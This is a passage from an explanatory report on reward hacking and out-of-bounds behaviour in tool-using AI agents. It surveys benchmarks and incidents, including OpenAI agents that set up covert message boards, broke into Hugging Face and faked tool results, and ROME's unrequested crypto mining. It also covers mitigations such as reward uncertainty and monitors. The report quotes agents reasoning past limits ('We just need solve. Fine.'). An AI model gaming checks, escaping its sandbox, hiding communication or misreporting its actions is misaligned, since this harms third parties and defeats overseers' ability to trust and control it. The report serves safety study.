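In *BaitBench*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) hid shortcuts in the data that agents were supposed to analyse, so using them didn't depend on any special file or permission. The agents had to write a program that predicts a number or a category, and to raise its score on a public test set.

In one task, records from the same user or device appeared in both the training data and the public test. Each user's values included a personal offset that nobody could predict from the other information. An agent could get an excellent public score by looking up the user's earlier values, but this method was useless for new users. The researchers therefore also scored each program on a held-out set containing only new users, which the agent never saw.

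Two language models, acting as judges, classified 57.1 percent of runs across seven agents as reward hacking, with rates from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. On the numerical tasks, the typical prediction error was about 1.0 worse on the held-out set than on the public one in runs classified as hacking, and 0.01 worse in the others. This gap doesn't independently confirm the classifications, because the judges had access to the held-out scores, but it does show that the flagged programs failed on new data.

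A second version of the instructions warned agents against this kind of shortcut, but it lowered the average hacking rate by only 6.2 percentage points. One model's rate fell by 24.4 points, while another's rose by 8.3.

Prasad and colleagues supply the independent measure that the procedure needs, but they gave every agent data that contained a shortcut, so their results can't show whether the agents would have built better programs without one. The benchmark also shows that an inventory has to include the data, because an agent that may edit only a single file can still use a shortcut in the data.

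### Cheating in security tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating in its own tests of hacking skill, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system while following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts a model as cheating if it breaks those rules or goes outside the scope of the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) gives the cheating rates, each based on 475 runs.

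| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, chance alone could produce a difference of two or three points, so we can't read much into the exact order of the models. The rates are also lower limits, because the language model that searched the transcripts may have missed some attempts. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and thinks the details of each model's training matter a good deal.

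AISI had set up one test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and failed. Internet access may be a single item in a list of permissions, but it lets the agent use every outside service that will run its code.

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was allowed, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, though in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. A tester therefore can't use the agent's own account as the independent measure.

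### Whether cheating outlasts the tools

If an agent learns to cheat with its tools, taking them away may not restore its earlier behaviour. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model. They trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with exploitable rewards, in which it could make up to 32 tool calls. They also trained two versions that had first learned a set of written rules, including a rule against gaming evaluations.

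The tests in ImpossibleBench are faulty, so no correct program can pass them. On one set of its tasks, with tools available, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent. The two versions that had learned the rules reached 52 and 13 percent.

The researchers then gave the models the same tasks without the tools they had used in training. Before reinforcement learning, all the models rarely cheated without tools. Afterwards, both versions that had learned the rules also cheated without them. A model can do this by writing code that returns the wrong answer a faulty test expects.

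To check whether any training on code would have had this effect, Khursheed and colleagues trained the same two versions on ordinary bug fixes, restoring the original tests before grading. With tools, one version then cheated on 0.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 52 percent after the exploitable training. The other cheated on 6.4 percent, compared with 13 percent. Exploitable rewards therefore seem to be the main cause of the cheating in the first version. The evidence for the second is weaker, especially since each figure for ordinary training comes from a single run.

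To learn how a tool affects training, a designer should therefore start two copies of the agent from the same point, train one with the tool and one without, and test both with and without it. Removing the tool only after training shows how the agent performs without it, but not how training with the tool changed the agent. The experiment used only one model, with 20 billion parameters, and larger models may carry over more or less of what they learn.

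### How few studies vary only the tools

Very few studies change only an agent's tools. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), for instance, kept the same impossible coding tasks and varied whether agents were told that a human auditor would review every file change. Jain sealed the git history and restricted internet access at the same time. Claude Opus's scores then dropped sharply, but the result doesn't show how much each route contributed. Thaman's test of reduced file access comes closer to isolating the effect of access, as does ImpossibleBench's comparison of agents that could edit, read or not see the tests.

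*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) provides more evidence on web search. It compared the same models with and without retrieval. With retrieval, the models answered more accurately but refused fewer harmful requests and showed more bias. Extra safety instructions didn't reliably reverse the decline in safety. This decline can happen even when the retrieved pages contain nothing harmful. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), the harmful content in the answers came from the model itself.

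A reward for accuracy would have counted retrieval as a clear improvement, so these results show the pattern the procedure is meant to detect. However, they measure the behavior of finished models, which nobody was training on that reward. They also concern a tool that only reads. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) studies a tool that fetches a single web page and leaves to future work the direct risks of tools that send messages, make payments and run code. Those tools can change things outside the conversation, so a mistake with them can do more damage.

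None of these studies trained the same agent on the same reward with and without a new tool, then compared the reward with the intended result. Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment comes closest, but it gave the agent finer control over acceleration instead of a new tool. A designer therefore can't look up the likely effect of a particular tool and has to run the test.

### What a clean result rules out

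Suppose the agent gets a new tool and takes no shortcuts in 40 test runs. If its real exploit rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

For 40 runs, this chance is 5 percent when $p$ is about 7.2 percent. The test therefore rules out rates above roughly 7 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not lower rates. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of this limit.

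| Independent runs without an exploit | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 475 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Thaman gave each model 40 task instances, ten of each kind, and reports an upper limit of at most 1.3 percent on the exploit rate for the two models with no exploits. This limit is lower than 7 percent because it counts every separately scored step as an observation. If an agent that is honest in one step of a task tends to be honest in the others, the steps provide less information than the same number of independent observations would, and the real limit is higher.

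The limit also applies only to tasks like those in the test. Thaman gave the models harder versions with more data, tighter limits and the same shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from zero to 1.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's from zero to 1.2 percent. Neither increase is statistically convincing on its own, but the rates of all 13 models went up.

A low cheating rate can also mean that the agent hardly tried. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate in BaitBench, but it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the runs with at least one recorded experiment, its cheating rate was 46.8 percent. A tester should report both how often the agent attempted the task and how often it cheated.

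An exploit that is too rare to appear in a test can still turn up in training. If an agent cheats once in 1,000 runs, there is a 96 percent chance that none of 40 test runs will include cheating. Khursheed and colleagues ran 50 rounds of training, with 40 tasks per round and eight attempts per task, for 16,000 attempts in all. Even if the rate stayed at one in 1,000, about 16 of those attempts would cheat and could earn reward for it.

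## Recognising the failure in tool-using language models

A cheat that turns up once in a thousand attempts matters little unless training makes it more common. OpenAI found evidence that this had happened in models that, during a test in July 2026, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For its technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, OpenAI searched millions of past training and test runs for similar behaviour.

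### How a broken task rewards a detour

The failure starts when an agent can't do a task as intended. In May 2026 OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete from several linked files, but the agent couldn't open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task, and it says such faults are hard to avoid because training runs are huge and the systems around them are sometimes unstable or misconfigured.

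When an interface lacks a function that a task requires, an agent can give up or look for another way. One agent had to publish a post on a practice social-media site with a particular date and hour as its "updated" time, but the interface had no function for setting the time. The agent searched its surroundings and found that its browser was running with full administrator rights. It used them to change the time directly and received a positive reward.

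The grader scored the result correctly, because the post showed the required time. But nobody had decided how to score taking control of the machine, and the reward included no penalty for it.

In a different task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and check whether its own outputs matched. The agent found a weakness that let it reach the hidden copy, then submitted that copy as its own work. The grader gave a high reward, although the agent had recreated nothing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account, quotes the agent's written reasoning, in which it briefly questioned whether this was allowed before continuing, "We just need solve. Fine."

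Broken tasks are especially likely to train an agent to take detours. In one common training method, the agent attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces whatever it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at an impossible task. If all eight score 0, none is above average and the agent learns nothing. If seven score 0 and the eighth scores 1 by an unforeseen route, the average is 0.125 and the eighth attempt is 0.875 above it, so training on this task reinforces only the detour.

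Ordinary tasks may do little to undo the lesson. Let $b$ be the share of tasks that are broken, $s$ the chance that searching the surroundings solves a broken task, and $c$ the average reward the agent loses by searching during a working one. Searching pays on average if

$$b\,s > (1-b)\,c.$$

If 2 percent of tasks are broken and searching solves a quarter of them, the left side is 0.005. If searching lowers the reward on a working task by 0.01, the right side is 0.0098, so training discourages searching. But if an agent searches only when it is stuck, it loses almost no reward on working tasks, so $c$ is close to zero and training encourages searching even if very few tasks are broken. This fits OpenAI's finding that agents probed their surroundings most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or faulty.

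OpenAI used automated monitors to search the agents' written reasoning from one of the training runs for the model mainly responsible for the intrusion. Out-of-bounds probing became more frequent over the part of the run that OpenAI examined. Most of it involved looking for hidden files or grading code, inspecting network and system settings, and testing the limits of tools. Agents also left each other unauthorised messages. The overall rate of these messages stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

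The increase is what we would expect if rewards were reinforcing the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that they were. An agent that gets better at everything will also get better at finding ways around obstacles, and OpenAI reports no comparison run in which such workarounds were not rewarded. OpenAI writes only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did later. Better evidence of cause comes from small experiments such as the one by Khursheed and colleagues, where one version of a model cheated far more after training on exploitable rewards than after training on ordinary bug fixes.

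### The Hugging Face incident

The test in July was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can attack software through one specified weakness. The agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI switched off several safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a public model.

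OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without the internet. But the agents could install software from an internal server, and during training some discovered that they could also leave files on it. In the first message left this way, an agent asked whether anyone had a missing protein data file. Other agents found these messages and began to answer. By late May, agents were also using weaknesses in the server to reach the internet.

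In early July this traffic brought the server down. OpenAI closed the routes it had found and rebuilt the server, which erased the messages. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and the next day agents were writing to each other again, this time in folder names.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the safety organisation Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. They used login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, and between July 11 and 13 they ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems and copied some private data.

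Across many attempts, no OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Yet OpenAI found that these tasks made up 93 percent of those discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to find solutions online, but METR found that they hardly needed any. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the published ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether an agent used the intended weakness, and they expected to fail that check.

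Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes METR and Redwood's conclusion that the agents then spent nearly all their effort trying to convince the automated scorer that they had obtained their flags legitimately. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the second check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had, and OpenAI confirms that the intrusion did not improve the scores.

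Unlike in the usual picture of reward hacking, breaking into another company earned the agents no extra reward, so a designer who listed every action that was rewarded too highly would have missed this one. The agents were acting on a false belief about how the scorer worked. An agent in the habit of investigating its grader can therefore do harm even where this gains it no reward.

METR's evidence has limits too. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. This analysis labelled about 60 percent of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 percent as mainly seeking task solutions or other agents' records. METR had no time to check these labels closely. It also agreed not to investigate how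 the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on that comes from OpenAI alone.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One conceded this and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

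At least a fifth of the agents also showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions to mislead the scorer. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Yet METR found faked tool results in about 7 percent of the transcripts OpenAI gave it, although all the faked results looked like small tests. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts. Either way, an investigator can't assume that a transcript shows what an agent did.

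### What monitors and prompts would have changed

OpenAI first ran ExploitGym without the instructions and software that surround its models in its products. After the incident, it repeated the test with the instructions and software from Codex, its coding agent. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall to less than 1 percent of its earlier level. The instructions and software changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

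Even a hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the attack. If the number of participating agents had fallen by the same factor, about seven would have remained, and METR traced both the first working credentials and the first method of extracting data from Hugging Face to a single agent. But a smaller group would have had fewer discoveries to share and might never have reached either step.

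OpenAI also tried two kinds of monitor on the incident. One is a model that reviews tool calls needing special permission before they run, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested. The other reads the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI estimates that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI already understood the incident, so these results are weak evidence of how well the monitors would catch an unfamiliar detour.

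An early warning also has to lead to action. On June 27 a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the software server as a message board, but said the test didn't need to stop. Another team had noticed message-board activity a month earlier. The leaders who dealt with the server outage in July didn't realise its significance, and OpenAI didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20.

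### What happened with ROME

A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME, an open-source agent for programming and other computer work. During training, Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged the team's servers for trying to reach internal network resources and sending traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

In *Let It Flow* (2025), the researchers report that they first suspected a network misconfiguration or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring in different runs, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. In the most striking case, the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have given someone there remote access. It had also used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

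*Let It Flow* describes these actions as "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The matching timestamps are good evidence that an agent caused the traffic, but they don't show why. An instrumental action is a step towards some goal, but the paper identifies no goal that mining served, and states that mining was neither requested nor required for the task.

*Let It Flow* does not report whether episodes with mining earned more reward, whether mining became more common during training, or what the agent's reasoning contained. Such evidence could have supported the explanation, and OpenAI gives at least some of all three kinds for its own agents. *Let It Flow* also does not compare the agent with a model that had not been through reinforcement learning.

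ROME may not have been the model responsible. The paper describes the episode in its account of how the team collected training data, when several language models were producing example runs, although the passage itself refers to reinforcement learning.

A later social-media statement attributed to the team gave a more ordinary explanation. According to the statement, a model was asked to investigate unusually high processor use on a server, and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. If that is right, the mining was a poor way of doing the task, not an attempt to acquire money or computing power. The title of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) goes well beyond what the evidence supports.

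### Why the habit carries over to new tools

Training apparently taught OpenAI's agents something general, such as looking for other uses of a shared service when stuck, rather than one specific trick. After OpenAI erased the first message board and closed the routes it knew about, agents took only about two days to find a different way of leaving messages. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had set one up about five hours earlier, so at least two agents seem to have had the idea separately.

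One action can be an example of several habits. The agent that copied the software library exploited a particular testing interface, but it also looked for a weakness in its surroundings and put passing the check ahead of doing the task. Rewarding that action may strengthen all three habits, and the last two are useful with tools the agent has never seen.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that the effect can be much broader still. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real training tasks that were open to those cheats. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the tasks had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had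 it work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but largely avoided the wider misbehaviour. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour depends partly on whether the model treats the rewarded action as breaking a rule. The researchers had taught the model the cheats and chosen tasks vulnerable to them, so the 12 percent figure isn't an estimate for ordinary training.

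In July 2026, the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, which examined a narrower tendency, siding with the grader. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run sided more with the grader.

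Since the researchers had supplied the beliefs about what the grader would reward, this preference is hard to explain as a trick the model had memorised for one task. It resembles what METR saw in the ExploitGym agents, which worked hard to satisfy a check that they only believed to exist. But the study followed a single training run, and it left out safety training, which could change the result.

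In December 2026 researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood published a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

A simple count shows why this could happen. Suppose training consists of 100,000 attempts. Each environment has its own trick, which the agent stumbles on in one of every 1,000 attempts in that environment. The agent also stumbles on a general strategy, such as finding out what the grader checks, in one of every 1,000 attempts across all environments.

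| Environments | Attempts in each | Expected uses of each local trick | Expected uses of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |

Training an agent in ten environments gives several chances to reinforce each trick that works in only one of them. If the agent trains in a thousand environments instead, it will probably never find a given trick of this kind, but it will use a strategy that works across environments just as often as before. Honest problem-solving is also a general strategy, so varied training can strengthen good habits in the same way. The outcome depends largely on whether the graders share weaknesses that one dishonest strategy can exploit.

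### Broken tasks, weak instructions and persistence

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. These causes, along with weak instructions, might explain much of what happened even if training had never rewarded workarounds.

Broken tasks clearly played a large part. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness. But most agents with an unsolved task never used the message board. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, with the tasks spread evenly, about 4,400 would have had one of the 198 unsolved tasks, and only about 1,200 agents used the board. A broken task gives an agent a reason to look for another route but doesn't determine what the agent will do.

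Persistence partly explains the difference, because an agent that can work for longer has more chances to come across a detour. OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to use the message board.

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the persistent prototype and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't tell whether the prototype's agents were more likely to join without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. Persistence doesn't explain why the agents kept going after recognising that the attack was out of bounds.

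Agents may have joined the attack partly because others did. METR looked at 533 agents that were already using the board before the attack began, and more than 90 percent quickly joined in. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes this cooperation carried over to channels it had never approved.

METR reports that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. A rule about which solutions count doesn't tell an agent whose computers it may enter. Forlini notes that OpenAI hasn't published the prompt, so outsiders can't check whether it also told agents which systems to leave alone. Adding the Codex instructions and software had a large effect, which suggests that clearer limits could help, but the agents' own reasoning shows that not knowing the limits wasn't the only problem.

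All of these causes could have operated alongside a habit learned in training. To measure how much the habit contributed, a developer could train two copies of a model, one of them with the broken training tasks repaired, and then give both the same impossible test with the same instructions and time. OpenAI has reported no such experiment. The result would matter to a designer because repairing the tasks in a test removes the immediate cause, but an agent that has learned to look for workarounds will do so again at the next obstacle.

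### Warning signs

In both OpenAI's and Alibaba's cases, network and server monitoring raised the alarms that led to an investigation. The ROME team notes that its training curves hadn't revealed the problem. A blocked connection or an unexplained outage during training is therefore worth checking against the timestamps of the agents' tool calls, even if the reward looks normal.

Another sign is that an agent uses equipment for something other than the work it was provided for. OpenAI's agents turned a software server into a message board, and the Alibaba team found that processors meant for training were mining cryptocurrency. Observers could see both uses without knowing the agent's motives.

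Recurring trouble is more worrying than a single incident. The suspicious traffic at Alibaba recurred across runs, and OpenAI's agents replaced their message board soon after losing it. If an agent finds a second route when the first one closes, the designer should suspect a general habit and not just a single weakness.

Success on a task that should be impossible can also be a sign of this failure. The post with the altered time earned full credit on a task that the interface couldn't perform, so a designer who had listed the tasks with missing functions or files could have flagged it for review. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of similar incidents across the major AI developers, so the same check would apply at other companies.

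Where written reasoning is available, the same pattern appears in training and in the intrusion. An agent asks whether something is allowed, finds no clear permission, and does it anyway. The agent that copied the software library did this in training, where OpenAI would have lost one completed task by stopping it.

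## Detecting uncovered actions from uncertainty about the reward

In the OpenAI and Alibaba cases, the alarms went off after the agents had acted. A designer could catch some uncovered actions sooner by checking whether there is any basis for the reward an action receives. For example, the coding agent earns 1.0 when it edits its tests, but nobody judged what that action was worth.

### The written reward as evidence

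*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a way to calculate an answer to this question. Its agent treats the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. The designer chose that reward because it would lead to good behaviour in a particular environment, so it is good evidence about the designer's preferences there but poor evidence about anything that environment lacked.

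In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps a robot takes on grass. Let $\phi(\xi)$ be the features of a complete run $\xi$, $w^*$ the true weights, $\tilde w$ the weights the designer wrote down, and $\tilde M$ the environment the designer had in mind. The chance that the designer writes $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, E\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right),$$

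where the average is over the runs that an agent following $\tilde w$ would produce in $\tilde M$. The better those runs are by the true weights, the more likely the designer is to write $\tilde w$. The number $\beta$ stands for the designer's skill, and at zero the designer picks a reward at random. The agent then reasons backwards with Bayes' rule:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\,P(w^*),$$

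where $P(w^*)$ is how plausible the weights were to begin with.

For example, suppose the designer could have written only two rewards, one that makes the coding agent repair the program and one that makes it do nothing, and wrote the first. Under one candidate for the true reward, a repair is worth 0.9 and doing nothing is worth 0.4. With $\beta = 10$, the designer would then have a 99.3 percent chance of writing the repair reward. Under a second candidate, with the two values swapped, the chance would be 0.7 percent. The designer's choice is therefore about 148 times as likely under the first candidate as under the second.

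### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that crosses a map to reach a target. The designer wrote the reward for a map that was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the robot then had to cross maps that were 5 percent lava. On a map without lava, weights that penalise lava and weights that favour it lead to the same behaviour, so the written reward is not evidence for either over the other.

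The robot sampled sets of reward weights that fitted the evidence. It scored each step of a possible route by the lowest reward that any sampled set gave it, then chose the route with the highest total. Robots that planned this way entered lava in substantially fewer runs than robots that took the written reward literally.

In another version, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The two sensors had always agreed during training, so the robot couldn't tell which one the designer cared about. It went to a target that both sensors recognised.

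The robot could avoid lava even when the designer had no feature for it. In the hardest tests, it perceived each patch of ground only as 50 numbers. When the reward was a weighted sum of those numbers, the results were much the same as before. Every method did worse when a classifier first labelled each patch as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it could mistake lava for the target, and forcing lava into a known category hid the fact that it was new.

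### From lava to test files

The same reasoning applies to actions. If the coding agent never edited a test file in training, weights of −10, 0 and +1 on doing so fit the evidence equally well, because each predicts the same behaviour in training and therefore the same 99.3 percent chance that the designer would write the repair reward. Adding each weight to the 1.0 that the tests report gives these candidate values.

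| Weight on editing the tests | Full repair | Editing the tests |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.9 | −9.0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| +1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Lowest value | 0.9 | −9.0 |

A cautious planner compares each action's lowest value and repairs the program. An agent that averaged the candidates would also avoid editing the tests here, because the average weight is −3. But if the weights were −1, 0 and +1, their average would be zero, and the averaging agent would edit the tests for an average value of 1.0. The cautious planner would still repair the program.

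Worst-case planning can choose a different action when a constant is added to one candidate's values. Adding 20 to every value in the first row doesn't change which action is best under that candidate. But the lowest value for editing the tests is now 1.0, from the second row, and the lowest for a repair is still 0.9, so the cautious planner edits the tests. To prevent this, the designer has to give some reference behaviour the same value under every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several references, and the behaviour seen in training worked best. If a full repair is set to zero in every row, the lowest value for editing the tests is −9.9, however the rows are shifted.

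"Inverse Reward Design" acknowledges that its method can't tell lava from a pot of gold, because the robot has seen neither. The coding agent would avoid adding useful tests for the same reason it avoids tampering with old ones. The paper predicts that asking the designer about doubtful cases will matter more than avoiding them all.

### Disagreement among reward models

Inverse reward design requires working out how an agent would behave under each candidate reward, which is far too slow for a language model that writes code. A faster substitute is to train several reward models and compare their scores. A reward model is a neural network that learns to score behaviour from examples, often pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Developers can start each model from different random settings or train it on a different sample of the examples. The models learn similar scores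 where examples are plentiful, but their scores can differ where there are no examples, because little constrains them there.

Suppose four reward models score a familiar action and a new one.

| | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar action | 0.62, 0.60, 0.61, 0.59 | 0.605 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| New action | 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

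A designer with only the first model would have seen 0.9 for the new action and preferred it. Averaging the four models' scores reverses that choice here, but it isn't always enough. A new action with scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 averages 0.65, which still beats the familiar action until subtracting the standard deviation lowers it to about 0.35. To detect uncovered actions, the designer can flag any action whose standard deviation is well above those of familiar actions.

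There are other ways to combine the scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common ones come from a single formula. For $n$ models with scores $r_1$ to $r_n$, its cautious form is

$$-\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-r_i/\tau}\right).$$

The value of $\tau$ sets how much one model's low score counts against three high scores. When $\tau$ is large, the result is close to the mean, and as $\tau$ shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. For the new action above, the result is 0.42 with $\tau = 1$, 0.21 with $\tau = 0.1$ and 0.11 with $\tau = 0.01$. Truncating the formula's series expansion after the first correction gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

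### Discounting reward that nobody can vouch for

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tested an agent that reduces an action's score as doubt about it grows. The agent keeps five separate estimates of each action's long-run value and also receives reward scores from three simulated human annotators. With the settings in the experiments, an action's adjusted score is

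$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda\,(\sigma_m + \sigma_h)/2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average estimate, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among the estimates, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among the annotators, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly doubt counts. If $\lambda$ and both kinds of disagreement equal 2, an estimate of 10 falls to 2, below a certain 4.

The agent moved around a grid with a goal worth 10 and traps that gave a visible reward of 4 but lowered the true reward. On a small grid with one trap, Singha also removed parts of the method to see which mattered.

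| Version of the agent | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 16.2 |
| Measures both kinds of disagreement but doesn't discount | 13.5 |
| Discounts for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounts for disagreement among its estimates only | 4 |
| Discounts for both | about 0 |

The average true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0. On a larger grid with three traps, visits to the traps over the last 100 episodes fell from about 4,290 to 274. With three other algorithms that limit risk in different ways, the agent made between 4,301 and 4,367 visits. One of these algorithms penalises unfamiliar actions, which does little to keep the agent out of a trap it has already visited thousands of times.

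These results show that measuring uncertainty does little unless it changes the agent's reward. They are weaker evidence that uncertainty would reveal a real exploit, because Singha programmed one of the three annotators to score erratically at the traps, so the disagreement appeared there by design. The agent's five estimates are also learned from the same visible reward, so with enough visits to a trap, all five can converge on a high value for it. Dividing an estimate to penalize uncertainty works only when the estimate is positive, because the same formula turns an uncertain −10 into −2, which ranks above a certain −4.

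Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a discount without building in the disagreement. They had a small language model write up to 512 answers to a question and used a reward model to pick the best. Generating more answers raises the chance of finding a good one, but also of finding a bad one that the reward model overrates. To detect unusual answers, they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. A large prediction error means the answer is unlike those in the training data. They subtracted this error from the reward, whereas open-ended learning adds it as a novelty bonus.

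| Questions | Reward model alone | With the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH-Hard) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The figures are the share of correct answers when the method had 512 answers to choose from. The second network had trained only on school arithmetic, so the other two rows test it on material it hadn't trained on. In both of those rows, ignoring the reward model gave the best result. On the mixed reasoning questions, the answers the reward model scored highest were nearly always wrong, and picking the most ordinary answer would have worked far better.

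The second network's prediction target also matters. In one series of tests by Yu and colleagues on school arithmetic with 512 answers, predicting the reward model's own activity gave a result of 81.0 percent, while predicting the output of a random network gave 74.9 percent at best. This suggests that a useful measure of novelty should depend on the features the reward model uses. However, the experiment only involved choosing among finished answers, and an agent trained against a penalty based on this measure could learn to produce bad answers that look ordinary.

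Caution early in training may not carry over to later stages. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on stored data can worsen reward hacking when the model later learns from new attempts.

### Reward models facing unfamiliar tools

Most reward models learned from ordinary text, so tool use is unfamiliar to them. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 1,500 pairs of tool calls, each pair containing one right call and one wrong one. The mistakes were often small, such as entering 5 players when the user asked for 6. Most of the reward models did poorly despite high scores on tests of ordinary text, while large language models acting as judges all scored above 80 percent. New reward models trained on 180,000 examples of tool use did better still, even at modest sizes.

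Training on some tools can also reduce performance on different ones. In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to judge single steps in a tool-using task, with examples from two collections of tasks. They then tested the judges on those two collections and on two others. The results below are the published accuracies averaged within each pair of collections.

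| Judge | Collections used in training | New collections |
|---|---|---|
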